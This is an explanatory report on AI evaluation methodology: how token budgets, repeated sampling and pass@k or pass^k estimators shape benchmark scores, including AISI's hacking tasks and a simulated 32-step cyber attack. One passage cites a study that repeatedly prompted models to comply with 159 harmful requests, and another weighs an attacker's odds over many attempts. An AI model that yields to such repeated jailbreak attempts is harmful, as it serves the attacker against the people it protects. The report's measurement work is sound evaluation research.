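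AISI's July 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, without specifying whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. This result and the paper's software results can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because they cover mostly different budget ranges. The paper's comparison begins at 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro, which is above the post's entire range, and at 7.3 million for TerminalBench, which is above 86% of that range on a logarithmic scale. Performance climbs steeply through the budgets that published evaluations use, and the paper measures only the gains that remain above them.

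Which figure matters depends on the evaluation. Readers can assume that a larger budget would have changed a SWE-Bench Pro score little if the run allowed 250 turns per task, but with a 50-turn limit, the score would still rise steeply with more turns. On TerminalBench, the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest time limit, and most tasks have far shorter ones. Most published TerminalBench attempts therefore end at a much lower point on the curve than the gain of 1.3 points suggests.

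### What newer models do with more tokens

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that no earlier model could, because it succeeds more often on tasks within its range, or because it needs fewer tokens. The researchers measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. A model "unlocks" a task if at least two of its attempts solve it, which excludes single lucky successes. Reach is the share of tasks the model unlocks. Reliability is the share of its attempts on unlocked tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks.

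They then estimated how each quantity changes with a model's release date. The table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty, with the efficiency coefficients converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens to solve a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's self-contained hacking tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
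| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |

The researchers conclude that reach and reliability drove most of the progress. Reach rose on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. The hacking tasks are a partial exception because token use fell by 75%, which is a large efficiency gain. Newer models also unlock harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this could hide some of their efficiency gains. When the researchers looked only at tasks that every model had unlocked, the broad pattern held, but the estimated token reduction on the hacking tasks fell to 60%.

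A tight budget favors models that need fewer tokens, and newer models did tend to start succeeding at lower budgets. But a tight budget also hides additional reach if the newly solvable tasks are long. For the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the paper's appendix clearly supports AISI's point that newer models gain more from higher budgets, because their curves rose faster once they had begun to solve tasks. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such relationship.

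Average scores also hide losses on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Two evaluators who pick different subsets of the same benchmark could therefore disagree about how much a new model has improved.

### Hacking tasks at higher caps

AISI and Irregular had found the effect earlier, in tests they published in March 2026. Each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on part of its private collection of hacking tasks, with high token caps. Scores rose with the budget for old and new models, and the new ones gained more. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This figure counts a task as solved after one success, so a few late successes spread over several tasks can raise it while adding much less to the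 average score.

The success rate AISI measured rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget, so each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many additional tokens as the one before. If a doubling adds 5 points, an extra 20 points requires 16 times the tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might score 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

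AISI and Irregular caution that their samples were large enough to show the trend but too small for precise success rates, so the curves and plateaus could shift. They could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the models', although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used large budgets. The data cover only hacking tasks, and AISI mentions METR results suggesting that some software tasks do not show the same continued growth.

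The Last Ones is a single, much longer task that simulates a 32-step cyber attack. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested models on it with limits from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Models earn partial credit for each completed step, so scores can rise with the budget long before any model finishes. According to AISI, no model completed the whole attack with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even by the most capable models, and could have compared models only by partial progress.

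Folkerts and colleagues, in a passage that METR quotes, attribute the progress of newer models to more efficient token use, which makes the early part of the curve steeper, and to deeper specialist skills, which determine whether the curve flattens or keeps rising. A score at 10 million tokens reflects much of the gain in efficiency but may miss part of the gain in specialist skills.

### How the budget changes a time horizon

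A time horizon depends on the budget because longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. The relationship was roughly a power law, tokens ∝ time<sup>*b*</sup>, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1. Because the comparison used only the most token-efficient success on each task, wasteful attempts do not fully explain why long tasks use more tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted law, under which a task 60 times as long needs at most 60 times the tokens, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

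A fixed cap therefore cuts off long tasks first. To estimate a horizon at a given budget, AISI counts as successes only the attempts that succeeded within it, then fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success *p* to the human task time *T*. In the usual form of such a fit,

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub> *T*.

Here *b* is the steepness of the logistic curve, not the exponent above. At *p* = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is *T* = 2<sup>(*a* − 1.39)/*b*</sup>. When a higher budget turns failures on long tasks into successes, the fitted curve moves right and the horizon grows.

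For the best current models, AISI estimates an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, the estimate rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In both cases, the estimated horizon was six or seven times as long with 20 times the tokens. The longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in an earlier post, takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted.

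The budget also affects how fast the horizon seems to grow from one model to the next, but only if it lengthens some models' horizons by a larger factor than others'. In an invented example, an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes and a model released a year later has one of 2 hours, which is three doublings in 12 months, or one every 4 months. If a larger budget made both horizons four times as long, they would be 1 hour and 8 hours, and the doubling time would still be 4 months. If it doubled the older model's horizon and multiplied the newer one's by eight, they would be 30 minutes and 16 hours, which is five doublings, or one every 2.4 months.

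AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Its published doubling time of 4.7 months also comes from runs with 2.5 million tokens, but covers models released since late 2024. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 to get a "high-budget" doubling time would therefore mix two periods. Growth rates from two evaluators are comparable only if both the budgets and the ranges of release dates match.

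### When more tokens do not help

HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget making almost no difference. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, the usual published limit, and a cap more than 600 times as high added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak or absent. A model answering a medical question without tools can't check its answer that way. The benchmark's design could also contribute, because a small language model graded the answers. When the researchers had two stronger models regrade a sample, those two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.78. The flat curve could come from the limits of the models' medical knowledge, the grading, the scaffold or some mixture of these.

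An international exercise found a similar result on hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that government institutes ran to study evaluation methods. In the hacking part, which AISI led, two unnamed open models attempted two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier tasks). The models had ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the institutes also did some runs with 5 million.

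The institutes used the logs to estimate results at smaller budgets, from 10,000 to 5 million tokens. They counted an attempt as a success at each simulated limit only if it had originally succeeded and its total token use was within the limit. This is nearly the same as recording *κ<sub>i</sub>*, except that it overstates the tokens needed when an attempt continues after its first correct answer.

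"Model E" hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it gained almost nothing from 5 million tokens, and returns on both benchmarks had begun to diminish before 1 million. An evaluator who saw only the 81% figure would probably raise the limit anyway. It seems from the logs that Model E gained so little because it kept repeating itself. In 55% of its attempts, consecutive reasoning steps were more than 75% alike, compared with under 4% for "Model F". In one attempt, Model E wrote on successive turns that it was giving up, but stayed in the loop. Model F usually abandoned hopeless tasks early and hit the limit on only 19% of its Cybench failures.

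The simulation can underestimate success rates above 2.5 million tokens. The institutes pooled attempts from the two sets of runs, so an attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens counts as a failure at 4 million, even if the model would have succeeded with the larger budget. This makes the pooled curve look flatter than it should. Comparing the two sets of runs directly avoids the problem, and this comparison also showed a negligible gain for Model E on Cybench. To avoid the bias, an evaluator should calculate each point on a curve only from attempts that had at least that much budget.

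These findings are compatible with the steep curves from AISI and Irregular. The web sources in the exercise's first reference list were retrieved in July 2025, which suggests that both models predate the November 2025 releases on which AISI saw the largest gains. The two models also solved only around a tenth of Cybench, and a model that lacks the skill for the remaining tasks will waste extra tokens. The share of failures that end at the limit shows that the budget might matter, but confirming this requires testing with a larger budget or finding that the curve is still rising at the cap.

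Between steep growth and a plateau, scores can keep rising but with shrinking returns. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. These tasks have no final correct answer, so the curve tracks the best score so far. Because scores on different problems use different units, the researchers converted them to Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means winning about 10 games for every loss.

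They compared the agents with independent sampling, in which a system starts afresh on each attempt and keeps its best result. If all attempts come from the same distribution, a group with ten times as many attempts as another is ten times as likely to contain the best result. Independent sampling therefore gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Several agents gained faster than that at first. At the largest budgets, every agent's pooled curve was still rising, but by less than 400 points per tenfold increase. A slope test alone would show that such an agent can still improve, but not that fresh attempts would use the same tokens better.

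### Cutting a long run short

Reading a whole curve from one set of runs assumes that the first 2 million tokens of a 50-million-token attempt look like an attempt limited to 2 million. METR warns that this holds only if the model's behaviour depends on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to come. A model told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 2 million reading documentation and trying out ideas. With only 2 million, it might go for the most obvious solution. The longer attempt, cut off at 2 million tokens, would then count as a failure even though a real 2-million-token attempt might have succeeded. The curve would be too low at small budgets and too steep afterwards.

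Whether this problem arises depends largely on what budget information the scaffold gives the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, set budgets in dollars but withheld cost and token limits from the agents, disclosing only limits on certain expensive tools. This let the researchers calculate success at any lower cap from the same runs. However, a model cannot pace itself without knowing its limits, so it may score lower at every budget than it could with that information.

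*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses the opposite design. Each agent gets 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens, and can check at any time how much of each remains. This is closer to how someone with a fixed budget would want a capable agent to work. But an agent's score after 1 million of its 5 million tokens does not estimate its score under a 1 million token limit, so an evaluator who wants that figure has to rerun the test with the lower limit.

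An evaluator can measure the effect for a particular model by running a sample of tasks with a low limit that the model knows about, then comparing the score with the one at that limit on the curve from the long runs. If the two agree within sampling error, reading low-budget scores off the long runs is good enough for that model and those tasks. If they differ, a second evaluator who uses the low limit will not reproduce the low-budget end of the published curve, even with the same model and scaffold.

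## Sampling the same task many times

Instead of giving one attempt more tokens, an evaluator can spend the compute on more attempts. At a temperature above zero, a model takes a different path each time, so it may solve on the fiftieth attempt a task that it failed on the first. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

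pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 5%, pass@10 is 40% and pass@100 is 99.4%. Coverage is the average of pass@k over all tasks in a benchmark. It counts any success among the *k* attempts, so users get the full benefit only if they can tell which attempt succeeded.

### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator doesn't know *p*. The simplest approach is to make *k* attempts and check whether any succeeded, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each task, which is a very noisy estimate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the programming model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made extra attempts and counted the successes among all of them, giving *c* successes in *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*.

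Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible groups of *k* attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is the estimate of pass@k:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

If fewer than *k* attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment approaches the true pass@k. Chen and colleagues prove this with binomial algebra, but a shorter argument also works. Any given group of *k* attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The fraction C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) is the share of groups that fail entirely, so its expected value is also (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, even though the groups overlap.

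Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and the evaluator wants pass@10. The attempts can form 184,756 groups of ten, of which 43,758 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 43,758/184,756 = 1 − 0.237 = 0.763. With hundreds of attempts, these counts become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the paper includes a script that instead multiplies one fraction per success. In this example, the product is (1 − 10/19)(1 − 10/20) = 0.237.

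Substituting the observed success rate, 10%, into the first formula gives an answer that is wrong on average, because 2 out of 20 is only an estimate of the true rate. Here the substitution gives 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.651, eleven points below the other method's estimate. That would be exactly right if the true rate were known to be 10%. The table shows what each method would give if the true rate were 10% and evaluators repeated the 20 attempts many times.

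| Successes in 20 attempts | How often this happens | Substitution | Unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.0% | 0.401 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 0.651 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 0.803 | 0.895 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 0.893 | 0.957 |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 0.944 or more | 0.984 or more |
| Average | | 0.568 | 0.651 |

Substitution amounts to drawing ten attempts from the 20 with replacement. The same failed attempt can come up twice, and a duplicate adds no new chance of success. The error shrinks as *n* grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*. In the example, making 100 attempts instead of 20 would raise the average from 0.57 to about 0.63. Two evaluators who both substitute could therefore publish different values of pass@10 for the same model just because one made more attempts.

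The unbiased estimator can still be far off in any one experiment, which is why *n* should be well above *k*. When *n* equals *k*, there is only one group, and the estimate is again a 0 or a 1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of business workflows, gives the exact standard error for one task:

√( Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *h*(*c*)<sup>2</sup> Pr(*c*) − (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ),

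where *h*(*c*) is the estimate after *c* successes and Pr(*c*) is the binomial probability of that count. For a success rate of 10% and *k* = 10, the standard error is 0.48 with 10 attempts, 0.29 with 20 and 0.12 with 100. Averaging over many tasks reduces it further. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task and reported pass@k only up to *k* = 100.

They also found that the best temperature depends on *k*. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures help pass@100 because they make the attempts more varied, and only one attempt has to be right. A pass@100 score published without its temperature is therefore hard to reproduce. At temperature zero, where repeated attempts may be nearly identical, pass@100 could be barely higher than pass@1.

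### Ten thousand attempts per task

With 100 attempts, Codex solved 70.2% of a set of 164 short programming problems, up from 28.8% with one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how long such gains continue as attempts increase. They used five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), MATH (harder math word problems), MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs), CodeContests (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Lite (software repairs). They tested two sizes of Llama 3 and, on some benchmarks, models from the Gemma, Pythia and DeepSeek families. Most models made 10,000 attempts per problem, but the limit was 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange with tools.

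| Model | Benchmark | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |

With 250 attempts per problem, a weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system of the time, which solved 43% with one attempt. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. One suggested explanation is that their training data contained less code.

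Coverage often followed a simple formula, which the paper calls an exponentiated power law:

log *c* ≈ *a k*<sup>*b*</sup>, or *c* ≈ exp(*a k*<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *c* is now coverage and *a* and *b* are fitted numbers, both negative if coverage climbs towards 100%. With *a* = −2 and *b* = −0.3, for instance, coverage is 14% after one attempt, 60% after 100 and 88% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues describe the fit as less exact than the laws that relate a model's performance to its training compute. Some curves, such as that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs, do not follow it closely.

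Thousands of attempts also magnify faults in the verifier. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same solution. If a wrong solution passes such a test 1% of the time, a model that submits it 250 times has a 92% chance of getting credit. Removing these problems changed the SWE-bench results little. On GSM8K, the only problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the answer key. The smaller Llama model sometimes gave that wrong answer and got credit for it.

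When the verifier checks only a final number, a model can also pass by guessing. The researchers read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. This suggests that few of that model's correct answers were lucky, but it doesn't show how much of Pythia-160M's 57% on a harder benchmark came from luck.

### Exponential for one task, a power law on average

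On any single task, the probability that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. The fitted curves fall much more slowly, as a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure probability by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by the mix of easy and hard tasks in a benchmark.

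The simplest case is a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Average failure after *k* attempts is then

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1).

| Attempts | Failure on a task with *p* = 50% | Failure on a task with *p* = 1% | Average failure, rates spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 91% | 10% |
| 99 | practically 0 | 37% | 1% |
| 999 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

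Both single tasks end up far below the average. After *k* attempts, the model has solved nearly every task with a success rate well above 1/*k*, so the remaining failures come mostly from tasks with rates below about 1/*k*. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those tasks make up 1/*k* of the benchmark, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved.

The power depends on how success rates are distributed across tasks. If their density near zero is proportional to *p*<sup>*b* − 1</sup>, average failure eventually falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>. Conversely, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in average failure implies such a density near zero. An even spread has *b* = 1. With a smaller *b*, more tasks have success rates close to zero, so coverage rises more slowly.

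They checked the explanation on the Pythia results for 128 MATH problems and on data from a separate study that repeatedly tried to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average usually followed a power law. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded against it within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average's decline.

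This work confirms the pattern that Brown and colleagues found but attributes its slope to how many very hard tasks the benchmark contains for a particular model, so two evaluators who use different subsets of tasks should expect different slopes. The power law also cannot hold indefinitely as *k* grows on a real benchmark. Because the number of tasks is finite, average failure on the solvable tasks eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest of them. Any tasks that the model can never solve set a minimum for the average failure rate across the benchmark.

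Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already described coverage in similar terms, with a ceiling *A* for the highest coverage a model can reach. In this account, each task's failure probability comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Coverage is then

*A* × (1 − B(α + *k*, β)/B(α, β)),

where B is the beta function. With α = β = 1 and no ceiling, failure is the 1/(*k* + 1) of the even spread. For large *k*, the gap below the ceiling shrinks in proportion to *k*<sup>−β</sup>. Fitted to the 2024 coverage data, β was typically around 0.35, which means that halving the gap takes about seven times as many attempts.

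Levi also shows that assuming instead that tasks are equally hard but attempts are correlated fits the same curves about as well. Under this assumption, *k* attempts are worth only 1 + 2<sup>−κ</sup> + … + *k*<sup>−κ</sup> independent ones. If κ were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as about 19. An evaluator therefore cannot distinguish hard tasks from repetitive attempts by the shape of an average curve, but can do so by looking at the success count for each task.

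### When every attempt fails

An evaluator is likely to see no successes on the very hard tasks that shape the curve. With *c* = 0, the estimate of pass@k and its estimated standard error are both 0 for every *k* up to *n*. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, these zeros do not establish that the true success rate is zero.

When all *n* attempts at a task fail, we can still calculate an upper bound on the success rate *p*. The probability of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. This approximation, called the rule of three, is familiar in medicine, where the same problem arises with complications that have not yet occurred.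 *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against reading zero events as zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Attempts, all failed | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound on *p* | pass@1,000 at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no use | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | over 99.9% |
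| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 26% |

The last column matters when someone else can make more attempts than the evaluator did. After 100 failures, a success rate just under 3% is still plausible, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. A second evaluator making 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so a single success in a repeat run does not show that the first evaluator made a mistake or that the model has changed.

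The first row applies to Epoch AI's run on the 68 Erdős conjectures, in which each system had one attempt per problem. A single failed attempt adds very little to the good reasons we already have for thinking a long-unsolved conjecture is hard.

Ruling out small success rates is expensive. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, an evaluator needs 3,000 runs of one task with no successes. AISI paid about $10 per run on its hacking tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $30,000. Each bound also covers only one task. If 40 tasks have no successes and the evaluator wants 95% confidence in all 40 bounds together, the 3 in 3/*n* becomes ln(40/0.05), or about 6.7.

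### Predicting pass@k from fewer attempts

Developers whose models have hundreds of millions of users may want to know pass@k for a *k* far larger than *n*, the number of attempts they can run on each task. The unbiased estimator does not exist when *k* is greater than *n*, so they have to extrapolate.

The usual method is to calculate pass@k for each *k* up to *n*, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line to larger *k*. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points all come from the same success counts, so they are not independent evidence. Some are also much noisier than others, but ordinary regression weights them equally. The power law may appear only at values of *k* larger than any in the data. In the paper's tests, the extended line often predicted pass rates above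 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting a distribution to the tasks' success rates and calculating pass@k from it. On synthetic data, this method estimated the slope of the power law with about a tenth of the error of the straight-line method. Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later found that it consistently underestimates pass@k at large *k*. It sorts the observed success rates into bins that are too wide near zero, where precision matters most.

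Their own method assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution and, without binning, finds the parameters that make the observed counts, including zeros, most likely. It also makes the next attempt on whichever task has the fewest successes so far, because easy tasks provide almost no information about large *k*. They tested it on stored results with 10,000 attempts for each of 100 to 200 problems, fitting it to a small sample and checking its predictions against the rest. For *k* between 10 and 1,000, its predictions were closer to the true values than those of both older methods.

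Even so, the method can converge on a wrong answer as the data grow, because real success rates need not follow a beta distribution. It also requires independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures. The stored results could not measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000, so the test provides little evidence about rarer events.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a limit on every method of this kind. The success counts from *n* attempts per task determine pass@k for *k* up to *n*, but generally not for larger *k*, however many tasks the benchmark has. For example, suppose a model scores 50% with one attempt per task. Its pass@10 would be 99.9% if it had a 50% chance of solving each task, but 50% if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not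 distinguish the two cases, since the expected score is 50% in both.

More attempts narrow the range but may leave it wide. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks, solves 60 of them easily and never solves the other 40. If those 40 are impossible for it, pass@1,000 is 60%. If it has a 0.3% chance of solving each of them per attempt, pass@1,000 is 98%, and the chance of seeing no success in their 400 attempts is still 30%, so the data fit both cases reasonably well. Fitting a beta distribution would give a single figure, but that figure would depend largely on the choice of distribution. In one comparison on GSM8K, Singh and Singh found that such a fit understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85, under one convention for smoothing the observed rates.

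A rough check shows whether an extrapolation is safe. The evaluator calculates coverage at the larger *k* twice, first with a success rate of zero on every unsolved task and then with the upper bound from the rule of three. The two results differ by at most two points if 2 of 100 tasks are unsolved, but by up to 40 points if 40 are. Another useful test is to predict the results of later attempts from the first tenth of the attempts, though this only checks the method up to *n*. Singh and Singh recommend separately reporting direct estimates, the range that the data allow, and forecasts that depend on a fitted model.

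### Succeeding every time

Pass@k is the wrong measure for a system that has to work every time. A customer whose refund goes to the wrong account is not helped if another attempt would have succeeded. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. For a task with success rate *p*, this is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Given *c* successes in *n* attempts, the unbiased estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes.

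If a model succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts at a task, the estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because with only four failures every group of eight attempts contains a success. The estimate of pass^8 is about 10%, because only 12,870 of the 125,970 possible groups of eight contain no failures. Pass@8 measures whether the model can do the task at all, given eight tries and a way to recognise success, while pass^8 measures how likely it is to serve eight customers in a row without a failure. The two measures are the same at *k* = 1.

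In *τ-bench*, an agent talks to a user simulated by another language model and changes records in a shop's or an airline's database. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the replies contain the information the user needed. The best agent tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%. The actual figure was higher because the agent was nearly perfect on some tasks and poor on others, so pass^k, like pass@k, cannot be calculated from the average score.

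The two measures can rank the same systems very differently, as results from more recent models show. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. The table shows the paper's counts for one setting and uses its model labels. Pass@8 is calculated from the number of tasks without a success.

| Model | Never succeeded | Succeeded 1 to 7 times | Succeeded all 8 times | pass@8 | pass^8 |
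|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 5 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 32% |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 68% | 24% |

Sol and Grok tie on pass@8, but Sol's pass^8 is eight times as high. Opus comes last on one measure and second on the other. All these figures are imprecise because there are only 25 tasks and *k* equals *n*, but a bank choosing between the models would learn little from pass@8.

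*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) raises a further objection to pass@k for agents that operate a computer. If the test environment never changes, a program that stored one successful attempt and blindly replayed its clicks would match the agent's pass@k score. The measure suits code generation better, because a programmer can run many candidate programs in isolation and keep one that passes the tests. Some attackers are in a similar position, since a failed attempt may do them little harm and they can usually tell when one has succeeded. If failures alert the defender, though, the attacker may get only a few attempts, and the evaluator should choose *k* accordingly.

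Evaluators can leave that choice to their readers by publishing the number of attempts and successes for every task. Anyone can then calculate both measures for any *k* up to *n*, which a single published pass@k does not allow.

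## Dividing a budget between attempts and picking an answer

Pass@k never falls as *k* grows, but every extra attempt uses more tokens. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. If the attempts produce different answers, the evaluator also has to pick one.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Suppose an attempt with *t* tokens solves a task with probability *q*(*t*). If the evaluator divides *B* tokens equally between *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

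1 − (1 − *q*(*B*/*k*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose a model succeeds half the time in a single attempt with 10 million tokens. Ten attempts with 1 million tokens each are more likely to produce at least one success if each short attempt succeeds more than 6.7% of the time. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 65%, and at 2% it is only 18%. Splitting the budget therefore helps on tasks that a model can finish quickly but often gets wrong, and hurts when the model needs most of the budget to work through the steps.

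*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes this comparison on its five main benchmarks, treating the opening part of each long attempt as a short attempt. The scores are averages over six models, and the ten-attempt scores are pass@10.

| Benchmark | Total token budget | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
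| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 million to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 million to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 million to 30 million |

The gains were large only on the two benchmarks where models answer questions without tools. On those two, a model can reach an answer in a few thousand tokens, and a new attempt may produce a different one. On the other three, models work step by step with tools, and ten attempts overtook one only when each had at least half a million tokens.

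The two options had equal token allowances but may have used different numbers of tokens. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the repetition guard stopped most failed attempts early, so part of the gain comes from tokens that the single attempt left unused.

HealthBench gives partial credit, and the researchers set the pass mark at 0.38, the median score across attempts, so a single attempt passes about half the time. They checked the grader against two stronger models and found that it had marked 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. They argue that such symmetric errors cancel out. That is true of an average, but a group of ten attempts gets credit for its best score, and the highest of several noisy grades is often too high. Some of the 28-point gain may therefore be grading noise. This is much less of a concern for Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader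 accepted only 1 of 2,186 answers that both stronger models rejected.

Splitting the budget between attempts helped newer models less. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the paper's correlations imply that the newer model gained less in 13 pairs on TerminalBench and in 10 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the trend was weakest. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one. Newer models solve more tasks in a single attempt, which leaves fewer for additional attempts to solve, and they make better use of a long attempt. An evaluator who splits the budget for every model may therefore understate progress between generations.

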